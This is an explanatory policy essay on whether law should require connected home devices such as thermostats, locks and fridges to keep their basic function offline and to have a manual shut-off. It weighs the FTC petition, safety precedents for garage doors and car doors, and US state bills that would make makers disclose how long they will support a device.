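# Should the law require connected home devices to work offline and to have a manual off switch?

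## What a local override is and how devices come to lack one

A connected home device is a household product that exchanges data with other computers over a network, such as a thermostat that takes instructions from a phone, a lock that opens by app, or a refrigerator with a camera inside. Older versions of these products worked alone, but connected versions often depend on remote servers run by the maker or a company it pays. If those servers fail or close, the product can lose some or all of its functions. Whoever runs the servers can also change how the product behaves after someone has bought it. This arrangement, in which the maker ties a product's functions to software it still controls after the sale, is called software tethering.

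The law could require a connected home device to keep performing its basic function (the task an ordinary buyer gets it for, such as heating for a thermostat or locking for a lock) without an internet connection. It could also require a manual off switch. Both are kinds of local override, a control on or near a device that lets a person operate or stop it without the internet and against remote commands. A thermostat dial that works during an internet outage does not meet this definition if a power company can remotely override its setting.

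### One command, three routes

When someone at home uses a phone app to turn the heating up from 19 to 21 degrees, many products send the request to a server outside the house. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells device makers a service that works this way, and its documentation describes the steps for connected devices in general. AWS keeps a record of each device on its own servers, with one field for the state that apps have requested and another for the state that the device last reported. The phone app writes "21" into the first field. The server sends the change to the thermostat, which adjusts its setting and reports back, and the app reads the new value from the server's record. The phone and the thermostat never communicate directly, even if they are a metre apart. If the thermostat is offline, the app can still write to the record, but the thermostat won't receive the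 change until it reconnects, which could be hours later.

Google's Nest thermostats have a similar dependence. Google's developer reference page, *Thermostat*, names the command, SetHeat, which carries a target temperature in Celsius. The company's support page for owners, *Troubleshoot your Nest thermostat is offline*, explains how to measure a message's round trip between the thermostat and the Nest servers, which should take less than 1.5 seconds. Older models can show a "Connected" status with remote control unavailable, which Google says may be caused by a fault in the Nest service. In that case, the app can't control the thermostat even if the household's Wi-Fi is working.

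Voice control can make a device depend on another company's systems as well as its maker's. Google's *Enable local fulfillment for Cloud-to-cloud integrations* describes a set-up in which a user asks Google Assistant to turn on the lights, and the Assistant passes the command to a server that the maker of the lights has to run. Both companies' systems must be working for the lights to come on, even when the user is in the same room.

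A command from the dial on the wall takes a much shorter route. The thermostat's own processor reads the new setting, compares it with the room temperature and switches the boiler on. Google confirms that the owner of an offline Nest can still set the temperature this way. Honeywell Home's *Will my thermostat still work if I lose my WiFi connection?* says the same about the company's Lyric thermostats, except that shortcuts, humidity levels and geofencing (changing the heating according to where the owner's phone is) exist only in the app and stop working when the connection is lost. Most people would count heating as the basic function and geofencing as an extra. Humidity control is less clear, at least for a buyer who chose the product for it, and lawmakers would have to settle such cases when defining any legal duty.

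The remaining route runs from an app or a hub, through the home router, to the thermostat, without using the internet. IKEA's *What happens if my internet goes down with Matter?* says that the company's hubs must be connected to the router but not to the internet. Matter is a standard for smart-home products that Apple, Google, Amazon and others developed and first released in October 2022. According to Home Assistant, a free program for running a smart home, Matter products always allow control over the home network without a cloud service. Consumer Reports concluded that these devices should therefore keep working even if the maker fails or closes its servers. The newest example is a thermostat that Schneider Electric developed with Apple, due on sale in the United States and Canada in early 2027. Electrek's *Apple and Schneider’s new smart thermostat could help cut your electric bill*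 (2026) reports that it supports Matter and Thread, a wireless technology that keeps it on the home network during an internet outage.

"Local" on a specification sheet can mean less than this, though. Google offers makers a software kit that lets a Google speaker send commands to a device directly over Wi-Fi. Google's system must first get a list of the user's devices from the maker's server, and if the direct route fails, it sends the command through that server. The kit makes a cloud system faster and more reliable, but it doesn't assure the owner that the lights will still respond after the maker's servers shut down for good.

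### Four capabilities that are easy to confuse

Public debate tends to put all of this under one question, whether a device "works offline". Four different capabilities are at stake:

1. Hand operation: a person at the device can use its basic function with no network at all.
2. Home-network control: an app or hub can operate the device over the home network with no internet connection.
3. Freedom to disconnect: the owner can take the device off the internet for as long as they like and keep the basic function.
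4. Manual shut-off: a physical control stops the device whatever its software or a remote party commands.

A thermostat can have any one of these without the other three. Suppose one has a dial that works during an outage, but it takes app commands only through the maker's server and shuts itself down after thirty days without contact with that server. It has hand operation, but the owner isn't free to disconnect it. If a hub on the home network replaces the dial and the thirty-day rule stays, the thermostat has only home-network control. A thermostat that keeps following its last heating schedule after the owner disconnects it, but can be adjusted only through the server, offers only freedom to disconnect. One that takes every instruction from the server but has a mechanical switch that cuts power to the heating has only a manual shut-off, which lets the household stop the heat but not start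 it.

Real products mix these capabilities. According to BGR's *Can You Use A Google Nest Thermostat Without Internet?*, a Nest without internet works like a traditional thermostat, so its owner has hand operation and, for heating, freedom to disconnect. That matters more now that Google has ended support for the first two generations. Home-network control is weaker on the older Nests whose app stops working when the Nest service fails. *What happens to your smart home when the internet goes down?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that many smart home devices keep basic or physical controls in an outage and others lose only their remote features.

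A refrigerator can keep running even when its owner can't adjust it by hand. *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (Buchmann, 2026) examines what might stop three smart fridges, from Bosch, Samsung and LG, from doing their job over a life of more than ten years. Of the eight uses Buchmann identified, only cooling needed no network connection. Some fridges have a reduced control panel, so their owners have to change the temperature through a phone app and the maker's cloud. The Samsung model, for example, requires an app and a personal account. If Samsung's servers closed, such a fridge would presumably stay cold at whatever temperature it last had. That would preserve the basic function if the function is simply cooling, but not if it is cooling to a temperature the owner picks, which seems closer to what people think they are buying.

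A physical button does not guarantee a manual shut-off either. Some Nest systems include a Heat Link, a separate box that switches the boiler on and off as the thermostat instructs. The box has a button, but according to Google's *Manually control heating when Heat Link is disconnected*, it can start the heating only when the Heat Link has lost contact with the thermostat. Otherwise, Google directs users to the thermostat or the app. The button is a sensible backup for a broken link in winter, and once started, the heating runs until someone turns it off. But software controls when the button works, so it would be little help to someone trying to overrule that software.

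The clearest case of a remote command overriding a working control comes from Colorado. In late August 2022, during a heatwave and after a failure at a power plant, the utility Xcel Energy took over the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes how Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported 88°F indoors. All the affected customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid a $100 credit for enrolling plus a smaller yearly sum, and an Xcel vice president told the station that this was the first time in six years that customers could not override the setting. KOA's *Power Company Took Over Customers' Thermostats Due To Energy Emergency* (2022) gives the same account.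 Tolleson's *Colorado Woman Says Smart Thermostat Wouldn't Let Her Lower the Temperature* (2026) covers a similar complaint about Xcel that circulated in August 2026, but the outlet could not verify it.

The lock-out wasn't caused by a fault in the thermostats or their connections, so a rule about internet outages would not have covered it. It also had a public purpose and the customers' agreement, although Talarico said he had no idea that a lock-out was possible. Google has run a comparable programme in which its servers change the temperature setting on a customer's Nest at a utility's request, but the customer can cancel the change by turning the dial. The two programmes could use the same hardware. Whether the dial overrides the remote setting depends on software and a contract, so a shopper can't tell by looking at the dial.

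### Why makers choose cloud dependence

Cloud dependence means that a function fails when the maker's or a third party's servers are unreachable. Some reasons for this design are well documented, and others are inferred from how the products work.

Remote access is probably the strongest reason for makers to route control through a server. Home routers normally block connections that start from outside, so a phone on a train has no easy way to reach a thermostat at home. If both connect to the same server, the phone can reach the thermostat without the owner changing any router settings, which also makes setup simple. Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) listed control from home or away as an advantage of cloud devices, along with the cloud's greater computing power for analysing device data and suggesting improvements. The drawbacks it listed were that the device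 stops working if the internet goes down or the company ends support, and that the owner no longer controls who has access to the data. The engineering choice has changed little since. Vuknić (2025) still sorts smart-home connections into those that run inside the home and keep working when the internet connection fails, and those that pass through the maker's cloud and depend on an outside service.

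Cost is also a plausible reason. A device that leaves scheduling and calculation to a server can use a cheaper chip, and an app can replace a panel of buttons. How much this saves is unclear. Schneider's thermostat will cost about $200, within the range Electrek gives for Nest and ecobee models, so control over the home network does not seem to price a product out of the market. But this is one product with Apple's name attached, and it is weak evidence about a $15 smart plug.

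The big platforms also push makers toward cloud control. A maker that wants its product to work with Google Assistant through the cloud-to-cloud method has to run a server, and local control is then extra work. The maker can use the server to collect data on how people use the product, or charge a subscription for functions that pass through it. Buchmann's list of long-term risks includes a switch to pay-per-use pricing, and even payment for each security update. Owners have a reason to want the connection too, since a device that no longer gets updates becomes steadily less safe to keep on a network.

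Most of these reasons explain why a maker would connect a thermostat to a server, but not why the thermostat should stop heating or accepting new settings when the server doesn't respond. A product can have both a dial and a cloud service, as a Nest does. The narrower reasons for leaving out the fallback are that it saves money on parts and engineering, and possibly that it strengthens the maker's hold over customers who depend on its server. This affects how much a legal duty would cost, because makers required to keep a fallback could still offer remote access, data analysis and updates.

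### How owners lose control

Control can fail in four ways:

- Temporary outage: the home's internet connection or the maker's servers go down and later come back.
- Planned shutdown: the maker sets an end of support, the date after which it stops providing updates or the services a device needs.
- Insolvency: the maker runs out of money, and perhaps nobody is left to run the servers or honour its promises.
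- Remote command or update: someone with access to the device limits, changes or disables it while its connection works normally.

Any of these events except a temporary outage can end in bricking, which means making working hardware useless through software, a remote command or the closing of a server. Offline operation means that a device can perform its basic function without the internet or the maker's servers. It protects the owner against outages, shutdowns and insolvency, but much less against a remote command. To guard against a remote command, the owner needs a control that can override it or a chance to disconnect the device before the command arrives.

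There are four positions on what the law should do. Supporters of a legal duty would require makers to keep a device's basic function available offline and to fit a manual shut-off. Supporters of disclosure and minimum support periods would let makers decide the design but require them to tell buyers which functions depend on a server and to keep that server running for a stated time. Advocates of a right to unlock and repair would let owners, or people they choose, replace the maker's software and servers with their own. Opponents of any new duty argue that existing law, competition and standards such as Matter can deal with the problem at lower cost.

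## The case for a legal duty, and what it would say

On September 5, 2024, seventeen American groups asked the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to act against software tethering. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) led the letter, and other signatories included the repair-guide publisher iFixit and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They accused companies of using software to "infringe on a consumer's right to own the products they buy". One example was the Snoo, a $1,695 connected bassinet whose maker moved some advertised features into a $19.99 monthly subscription. Existing buyers kept the features, but could not pass them on if they resold the bassinet. Another example was iKamand, a $250 temperature controller for a smoker, which stopped working just before the July 4 holiday in 2023, after a new owner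 took over its maker. The new owner then launched a competing $1,700 product.

The groups asked the FTC to do five things:

1. Require makers to print a guaranteed minimum support time on the packaging, and set expected lifespans for cars, large appliances and products installed in homes.
2. Require makers to keep core functions working without the internet or further updates.
3. Encourage tools that let owners reuse the hardware after software support ends.
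4. Protect "adversarial interoperability", which means letting outside companies sell tools that modify or convert a device whether or not its maker agrees.
5. Run an education programme to persuade makers to design for a long life.

In their three-sentence offline request, the groups ask that companies be required to keep a product's "core functionality" working when it loses its internet connection or its updates stop. Their examples are an e-bike that starts without a server or an app, an oven that still heats food, and a thermostat that can still control the heating and cooling system. They don't define core functionality any further, and the examples imply different requirements. The e-bike needs hand operation, because its rider must be able to start it without an app. But a thermostat that kept following its last schedule would arguably still control the heating, even if no one could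 change that schedule. The request wouldn't give owners a manual shut-off or a way to control devices over the home network.

It is also unclear how binding the duty would be. The groups said the FTC could write a formal rule or issue informal guidance. The law firm Debevoise pointed out that such guidance is only advisory, so the agency would still have to prove in each case that a practice was unfair or deceptive. Debevoise also said that the FTC has issued fewer than ten formal rules under the relevant procedure since 1975, and that they took six years on average. The firm thought the agency was unlikely to act before the change of president in January 2025.

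### What advocates have asked for since

Consumer Reports and its allies have since focused on disclosure. In 2025 they proposed a model law, the Connected Consumer Products End of Life Disclosure Act. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026), a bill that a legislative committee put forward in July, would require companies to state a support period and warn owners which features will stop, but would not require them to keep any function working offline.

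European consumer groups describe the same problem but mostly propose other remedies. Euroconsumers' *Software obsolescence as a business model* (2025) recommends minimum update periods, stronger enforcement, and rules that would let another provider take over a device's software. In *Breaking Free* (2026), the Norwegian Consumer Council comes closer in spirit to an offline duty. It imagines a connected product that "continues to work as you expected it to when you bought it", and it wants consumers to decide how they use the products they own. More than 70 consumer groups and other organisations joined the Council in writing to policymakers in Europe and the United States.

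The most demanding proposal comes from the Open Home Foundation, the Swiss non-profit behind Home Assistant. Its *Privacy in the smart home* (2025) calls for a legal requirement that data and control signals stay inside the home network by default. Devices would need a local interface that other software can use, covering their full functionality "wherever feasible". Makers could still offer cloud features, but the owner would have to switch each one on and could switch it off again without losing the rest. The foundation bases the proposal on privacy more than on outages, and it does not ask for a dial or an off switch. It has a stake in the outcome, since Home Assistant would be among the most obvious ways to use those local interfaces.

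The legal duty combines demands from different campaigns. Most of the requirement for hand operation comes from the 2024 letter, and the requirement for home-network control comes from the foundation. Neither campaign asks for a manual shut-off.

### Five arguments, and what each one supports

The maker of a connected product can alter it at any time after the sale, even though the customer owns it. To show how odd this is, the Norwegian Consumer Council points out that a furniture company can't send people into a customer's home to repaint the dining table or take off one of its legs. When the smart-home company Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owners began charging about €100 a year for previously free core functions on hubs and thermostats that customers had already installed. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* describes a firmware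 update from Echelon Fitness that removed offline use from exercise machines people already owned.

Of the capabilities, freedom to disconnect answers this complaint most directly, because an owner who can keep a product away from its maker can keep it as it was. But an Echelon owner would have had to disconnect before the update arrived, without knowing what was in it. A legal duty based on ownership would therefore have to cover updates as well as the product as sold. The ownership argument is also limited because people rent things willingly. Consumer Reports and its co-signatories seem to accept this. They want the FTC to treat a product as a subscription, and have the maker market it as one, if the maker can't give owners the means to keep using it without official support.

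**Safety in an outage.** A household locked out of its home or unable to turn on the heating in January has a more serious problem than one that has lost a sleep-tracking feature. This argument supports requiring hand operation, along with a manual shut-off for anything that heats or moves. Some makers already provide hand operation. When ecobee ended support for its first-generation thermostats after 16 years, it assured owners that they would still control the heating and cooling. The argument's weakness is its evidence, because the cases in the 2024 letter involve lost money and features, not injuries. To show harm to people, supporters of a mandate have to rely on cases where the power or electronics failed in other products, such as garage doors and cars.

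**Remote attack.** Once updates stop, a device can keep working while becoming steadily easier to break into, which Euroconsumers treats as a form of obsolescence. Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports said the Massachusetts proposal would help by "letting consumers know when to take insecure and vulnerable devices offline". Owners can follow that advice much more easily if the device still does its job offline, so security is a strong argument for freedom to disconnect. It also supports a manual shut-off, for an attack already under way. Hand operation alone helps much less, because an intruder can immediately reverse any setting the owner changes. Home-network control could even add a risk. The Open Home Foundation warns that one device on a home network may be able to discover a baby monitor there and reach its video, even if the owner has denied the monitor internet access.

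**Waste.** The world produced almost 54 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, by the figures Euroconsumers cites, and could produce 74 million by 2030. About 80% of it is not recycled. Right to Repair Europe's *Consumer Agenda 2025 2030* (2025) estimates that the end of support for Windows 10 alone could create up to 700 million kilograms of avoidable waste, and describes the same pattern in smart home devices. These figures don't measure how much waste comes from home devices that lost their servers, which is the only part an offline duty could prevent. That share is probably small next to the waste from computers and phones. This limited argument supports freedom to disconnect and home-network control together, because people may well throw out a smart bulb that still works from the wall switch if they bought it for the schedules and colours.

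Buyers can't see in a shop whether a device depends on a server. Euroconsumers thinks few people anticipate a shutdown when they buy. In a 2025 statement published by Consumer Reports, Paul Roberts of the Secure Resilient Future Foundation told owners that their devices would one day stop working or become insecure, "but you won't know when". For the 2024 letter, Consumer Reports checked the public documents and manuals of 22 appliance brands. Only IKEA, GE and Fisher & Paykel gave a set period for updates. Four more promised updates without saying for how long, and the rest offered vague warranty language or nothing.

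FTC staff accepted a version of this argument in 2016, after the shutdown of the Revolv home hub. K&L Gates' *Consumer Groups Request FTC Action on Software Issues for Connected Devices* (2024) quotes their view that reasonable consumers would not expect the hubs to become unusable, and that buyers "could not reasonably avoid" the injury. The agency took no enforcement action. But buyers' ignorance at the point of sale isn't a reason to require any one of the four capabilities over the others, and a clear label might fix it more cheaply than a design rule. It supports a mandate only if buyers would ignore the label, or if the person harmed isn't the buyer, such as a tenant, a guest or a child.

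### Are such duties normal?

The American safety standard for garage door openers is the best precedent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) applies to every home opener made for sale in the United States since January 1, 1993. A person must be able to detach the motor from the door by hand. The release handle must be red, easy to distinguish from the rest of the opener and adjustable to six feet above the floor, and a pull of at most 50 pounds must release the motor even when the door is jammed in the down position. Openers that don't attach directly to the door don't need the release if a person can move the door by hand from nearly any position. These details come from the 2015 edition, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) updated the rules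 to match a newer industry standard. The section that contained the release requirement was still in the code in June 2026.

The federal standard was a response to children being trapped under closing garage doors. California acted in 1990, according to the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's *SB 969 (Dodd)* (2018), and Congress followed with similar requirements for the whole country. The red handle is the closest thing in these precedents to a manual off switch, because pulling it disconnects the door from the motor. The door can then be moved by hand.

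California later found that a manual release was not enough. Wildfires in the north of the state killed 43 people in 2017, and at least five of them reportedly died because they couldn't drive out of their garages after the power failed. Wadsworth (2018) reported in the door industry's magazine that some elderly victims had been unable to use the emergency disconnect or lift the door. The California Legislature's *Automatic garage door openers* (2018) therefore bans the sale or installation, from July 1, 2019, of any home opener without a backup battery, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per opener. Adding a battery to an existing opener cost between $20 and $100. The manufacturers' association supported the idea but wanted the bill changed so that nobody would expect a battery to save lives.

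The bill, SB 969, is closer to an offline duty than the red handle is, because it requires a product to keep doing its ordinary job when an outside supply fails, as the 2024 letter asks of ovens and thermostats. It also shows that a control can satisfy a regulation and still be useless to a frail person in a hurry.

China's rule on car doors, the newest of the three, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires every door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release on the outside and another on the inside (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). Officials were responding to hidden and electrically powered handles that could be hard to operate or fail to open after a crash. Michigan Public (2026) describes China as the first country to impose such a requirement. Like the garage standard, the rule is exact. According to Gasgoo's *Officially Released!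 Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives*, the inside release must work independently, be visible and unobstructed, and carry permanent markings at least 10 by 7 millimetres. New models must comply from the start date, but IAA Mobility's *China to Ban Electronic Door Latches and Pop-out Door Handles by 2027* (2026) notes that already approved models may stay on sale for a time.

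Governments already require makers of ordinary consumer products to fit a fallback that works without electronics or mains power. But all three rules concern doors that can trap or crush someone, and in each case people had died or lawmakers had good reason to fear that they would. The basic function to preserve, opening the door, was obvious, and none of the rules deals with a maker's servers. The rules therefore support requiring hand operation on locks and heating well, but only weakly support requiring home-network control of a light bulb.

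### A rule in outline

A legislature that wanted the duty would have to write most of it from scratch. One version, based on the advocates' demands and the precedents, could work as follows.

The duty could use the definition in the Massachusetts Senate bill, which covers any physical product marketed to consumers that can connect to the internet, along with its app and the cloud systems it needs. The maker would declare the product's basic function before sale. A regulator could overrule a declaration that was narrower than the advertising, and would publish its own list of basic functions for common products. The basic function would include changing the main setting, so a refrigerator that stayed cold but didn't let anyone change the temperature would not comply.

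The required capabilities would depend on what goes wrong when the product fails:

| Class of device | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| Locks and powered doors | Hand operation, always available from the inside; freedom to disconnect; a manual shut-off for the motor, out of reach from the street |
| Heating and cooking | Hand operation; freedom to disconnect; manual shut-off |
| Lights, plugs, refrigerators, washing machines | Hand operation, including the main setting; freedom to disconnect; home-network control if the product comes with an app |
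| Cameras and speakers | Home-network control of whatever the device can do without outside data; a manual shut-off for the lens and microphone |

The duty would have two exemptions. The first, following the Open Home Foundation's allowance for what is "not yet feasible locally", would cover functions that can't work without outside data. The second, from the 2024 letter, would cover products that a maker openly sells as a subscription. Because any maker could avoid the duty by relabelling its thermostat as a heating service, the second exemption should not apply to locks, powered doors, heating or cooking. The law would need a separate provision on whether a grid operator may override a charger or a heating system in an emergency.

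The test would start with the router and go a little further:

1. Set the device up normally, install all updates, then pull out the router's internet cable and leave the Wi-Fi on. Where the rule requires home-network control, an app or hub must still operate the device.
2. Switch the router off. Someone with no account and no phone must be able to perform the basic function within a minute, using no more than a fixed amount of force.
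3. Cut the power and restore it, leave the device disconnected for ninety days, and repeat the previous step.
4. Reset the device to its factory state and set it up again without the internet.
5. Reconnect it and send a remote command that contradicts the manual control. The manual control must win.

A device that failed any step required for its class could not go on sale, and a maker could not release an update that made a passing device fail. The minute and the ninety days are only illustrations, but each step catches a different problem. The long wait exposes a thermostat that shuts down after thirty days without its server. The factory reset protects second-hand buyers. Oral-B sold a $230 toothbrush with Amazon's Alexa built in, then withdrew the app that connected the two. Anyone who bought the brush afterwards, or lost the Wi-Fi connection, could not use it as advertised. Only the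 contradictory command would have caught the Colorado thermostat lock-out, in which every internet connection was working.

### Three devices with the router unplugged

A smart lock with a keyhole outside and a thumb-turn inside passes the router test. An app-only lock is a harder case, but it would fail under the rule and need a keypad or a key. Even if the phone connects to the lock by Bluetooth, which doesn't need the internet, the app may still require the owner to log in through the maker's server, and a visitor without the app can't get in. The router test also doesn't cover a loss of power, the failure that killed people in California, so a lock would need a separate test with a flat battery.

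The manual shut-off is harder to specify. Turning a heater off usually puts it in a safe state, meaning that it endangers nobody. A lock has no single safe state, because people inside need it to open in a fire and to stay shut against a burglar. A control on the street side that overrode every remote command would help burglars, so the rule can require the override only on the inside. The rule can do little about a lock that has been offline for a month and still accepts a guest code its owner has since cancelled from abroad.

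Whether a cloud camera meets the duty depends almost entirely on how its maker describes the product. If the basic function is recording what happens at the front door, the camera can store video on a memory card or a box in the house, and the owner can watch it over the home network with the internet disconnected. Such cameras already exist: the Open Home Foundation's *You don’t own it if they can break it* recommends Reolink, one of its commercial partners, as a brand whose cameras work locally. A camera that sends everything to the maker's servers and keeps nothing would fail. Its maker could add storage, or it could declare that the basic function is watching the house from somewhere else, which no camera can offer without a connection. The regulator would have to refuse that declaration for any product whose packaging also advertises recordings, as many would. A camera that passed by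 storing video on a memory card would still have a drawback, since a thief who takes the camera may take the card with it.

The rule is hardest to apply to voice assistants. People buy them to answer questions, stream music and control other devices, and some answers, such as a weather forecast, have to come from the internet. The rule could reasonably require that, with the router off, a speaker can still set a timer, play music from a phone over Bluetooth and, if it is also a hub, switch the lights. Whether it must understand spoken requests without a server depends on what "feasible" means in the year of sale. Engineers would disagree about whether a device passes, and the answer would change as chips improve. A regulator could fix a list of spoken commands and revise it every few years, but the list might always be out of date. A requirement for a switch that physically disconnects the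 microphone is easier to apply to voice assistants, because it raises none of these problems.

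## The case for disclosure and minimum support periods

A law requiring makers to disclose how long they will support a device would leave the design to them, so no regulator would have to decide what a voice assistant must do offline. Supporters think that buyers who know how long support will last can avoid short-lived products. Most of them also want a minimum support period, so that a maker can't comply by promising only three months. A minimum costs makers more than a label, since they must pay for engineers and servers until the period ends, but it still lets them choose the design.

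### What buyers can find out now

In September and October 2024, FTC staff tried to find out how long makers would support 184 connected products. They chose well-reviewed or popular models in 64 categories, including door locks, thermostats and smoke detectors. For each, they spent up to three minutes on the maker's product page and up to three more searching Google. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the product pages (88.6%) gave no support period or end date. Staff could not find this information through Google for 124 products.

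Even the pages that mentioned support could mislead. Two advertised "lifetime" support, but one maker gave an end date of 2028 elsewhere on its site, and the other had stopped security updates in 2021. The makers of 30 products had published the support information elsewhere on their sites but left it off the product page, so a disclosure rule would cost them very little.

The staff did not open linked manuals or warranties, so the 89% figure is the share of product pages that didn't state a policy, and it doesn't show how many makers had none. The sample also favoured products that reviewers liked, so the rest of the market may well be worse. The staff suggested that failing to state a policy could already break federal law, depending on the facts, for example if a maker implied that a product would last and then stopped the updates it needed.

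Many owners don't expect support to end. For Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey*, the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,130 American adults in December 2024. Of those who owned a smart device, 43% hadn't known when they last bought one that it might lose software support. A disclosure requirement was favoured by 72%, while 13% opposed it but would think better of a company that gave the information, and 3% simply opposed it. The question didn't mention costs or higher prices, which probably raised support, though the margin is very wide.

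Among owners in the survey whose devices had lost support, 40% found out because the device stopped working and 39% because the maker told them. Afterwards, 35% kept using the device as before, and only 14% disconnected it and used it without its online functions. The published results don't separate owners who were warned from those who weren't, so they can't show whether warnings help. They do suggest that a security law shouldn't rely on owners to disconnect old devices.

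Seventy percent of people who owned large smart appliances expected them to remain useful after support ended, as did 58% of thermostat owners. A label could correct this expectation where it is wrong, but it wouldn't keep the products useful.

### The model act, clause by clause

Consumer Reports drafted its model law with U.S. PIRG, the Secure Resilient Future Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025), dated March of that year, works as follows:

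1. **Coverage.** The act applies to any consumer product that can connect to the internet, along with its app and the cloud systems it needs, if the maker built it after January 1, 2024.
2. **Support date.** The maker must give a specific date until which it guarantees technical support, security updates or bug fixes. The date must appear on the product's web page, and at the point of sale if the maker can put it there.
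3. **Length.** There is no fixed minimum. The period must not be inconsistent with "reasonable consumer expectations" about how long the internet-dependent features should last. The maker can extend the period but never shorten it.
4. **Lost features.** The web page must describe in detail what will stop working at the end of support.
5. **Notice.** The maker must notify owners six months before support ends and again on the day. Each notice must list the lost features and the security risks, and explain how to keep using the product securely, including by disconnecting it.
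6. **Rented equipment.** Internet providers must keep the devices they supply to customers updated, and replace them free of charge when support ends.
7. **Enforcement.** The state's attorney general can act against a maker. Anyone who suffers damage can also sue for documented losses, including lost wages, and for legal fees and a court order.

The March text defines support as technical help, updates and fixes, which doesn't clearly include running the servers that cloud-dependent devices need. A maker could arguably keep its promise by patching a lock whose server it had already closed. In December 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) issued a revision that defines support as a service ensuring that the product "continues to fully function".

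The revision also bans makers from selling a product in its last year of support. The March version mentioned a one-year gap, but only in a definition that none of its duties used. Makers must now send the date to retailers with instructions to show it to buyers, and the list of lost features must appear alongside it. However, the notice to owners no longer has to mention disconnecting the device.

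### Four state bills

California's SB 898 had the firmest minimum. *Connected consumer products* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, describes a version that required makers to provide at least five years of support and to give notice six months before it ended and again on the day. The committee's staff thought the disclosures would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because American courts generally allow states to require purely factual statements in advertising.

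The five years started when the maker first offered the product for sale, not when the customer bought it. A lock launched in January 2023 could lose support in January 2028, and someone who bought it in March 2027 would get ten months of support. SB 898 did not ban such late sales.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Connected consumer products* (2026) describes how the bill's author, Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, dropped the minimum support period in June after the Civil Justice Association of California asked for flexibility. The new text required a period consistent with a consumer's reasonable expectations, judged by the product's nature, price and advertising and by the periods offered for comparable products. That comparison would do little for buyers in a category where every maker offers two years. Another amendment let a maker shorten a promised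 period if insolvency seriously impaired its ability to provide support, or if it lost an outside service that it couldn't reasonably replace. A bankrupt maker may be unable to keep its promise whatever the law requires, but the second exception could remove much of the guarantee for a device that depends on rented servers.

Massachusetts S.3190 sets no minimum support period and has no reasonable-expectations test. It covers products sold from January 1, 2027, even if the maker built them earlier. It also gives buyers a stronger right to sue than California's SB 898, which relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets an injured buyer seek restitution and a court order but not damages. Under S.3190, if a maker ended support early and a customer missed a day's work to replace a lock that stopped working, the customer could claim the lost wages as well as the cost of the new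 lock.

The New York State Assembly's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) is the bill closest to the revised model act. It would cover products made or sold after January 1, 2027, except medical devices.

| | California SB 898, as amended in June | Massachusetts S.3190 | New York A.10132-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum support | What a consumer would reasonably expect | None stated | What a consumer would reasonably expect |
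| When buyers see the list of lost features | Six months before support ends | Six months before support ends | Before purchase |
| Sales in the last year of support | Allowed | Unclear: a one-year gap appears only in a definition | Banned |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation; buyers, for restitution | Buyers, for damages; also counts as an unfair or deceptive practice | Attorney general |

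As introduced, Vermont's H.630, *An act relating to adopting minimum security standards for connected devices* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), would require encryption, strong passwords and automatic updates for "a reasonable period after sale", but it would not require a published end date. One clause would bar updates that make a product unavailable for an extended time, which could cover a faulty update that bricked a device but not the closing of a server.

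None of the four bills would require a device to do anything once support ends. New York's bill would require the notice to mention disconnecting the product as a way to keep using it, but would not require the product to work when disconnected. California's AB 1921, a separate bill on digital games, would at least require operators to take specified steps on the day a service closes.

### Where the bills stand

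The Senate passed SB 898 by 30 votes to 8 on May 27, and two Assembly committees approved it by 11 to 4 and 8 to 3 in June (LegiScan, *CA SB898*, 2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee then heard the bill on August 13, and the result was "Held in committee" (CalMatters, *SB 898*, 2026). The two appropriations committees dealt with about 700 bills that day, according to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), and those they released had to pass the full house by the end of August. SB 898 therefore could not pass that session. Because the committee's job is to weigh what bills will cost the state, the outcome isn't a clear verdict on the policy.

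S.3190 came out of committee on July 22, 2026, and still needs votes in both chambers. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10132B* (2026) lists the New York bill in the Senate Rules Committee, which suggests that the Assembly had passed it. The Senate had not yet done so, and its last day in session for 2026 was June 4, as Lane reported in *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor* (2026). That day, senators passed a different disclosure measure, which would require makers to rate how easy their electronics are to repair on a scale of 1 to 10.

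### The industry's objections

The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 American technology companies, says it supports telling buyers about support periods, but it opposes making disclosure compulsory state by state. In February, it raised four objections to the New York bill in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026). It made the same objections in California.

One objection is that state rules don't match federal and international frameworks, so makers would have to follow several different sets of rules. The rules do differ on where the information must appear and who must receive it, but a single calendar date would satisfy all three disclosure bills, and many makers need one anyway. Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that brands selling in the United Kingdom must already publish how long they will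 provide support. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and sets a minimum support period.

The association also argues that a date alone may mislead, because products differ in how they receive updates and how much they depend on the cloud. It adds that shops would end up displaying old information. This second objection is weak. Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices* describes the date as a minimum that a company can extend, so an old box would usually understate the support. The first objection is stronger, since one camera could get security fixes within days while another with the same end date gets them only once a year.

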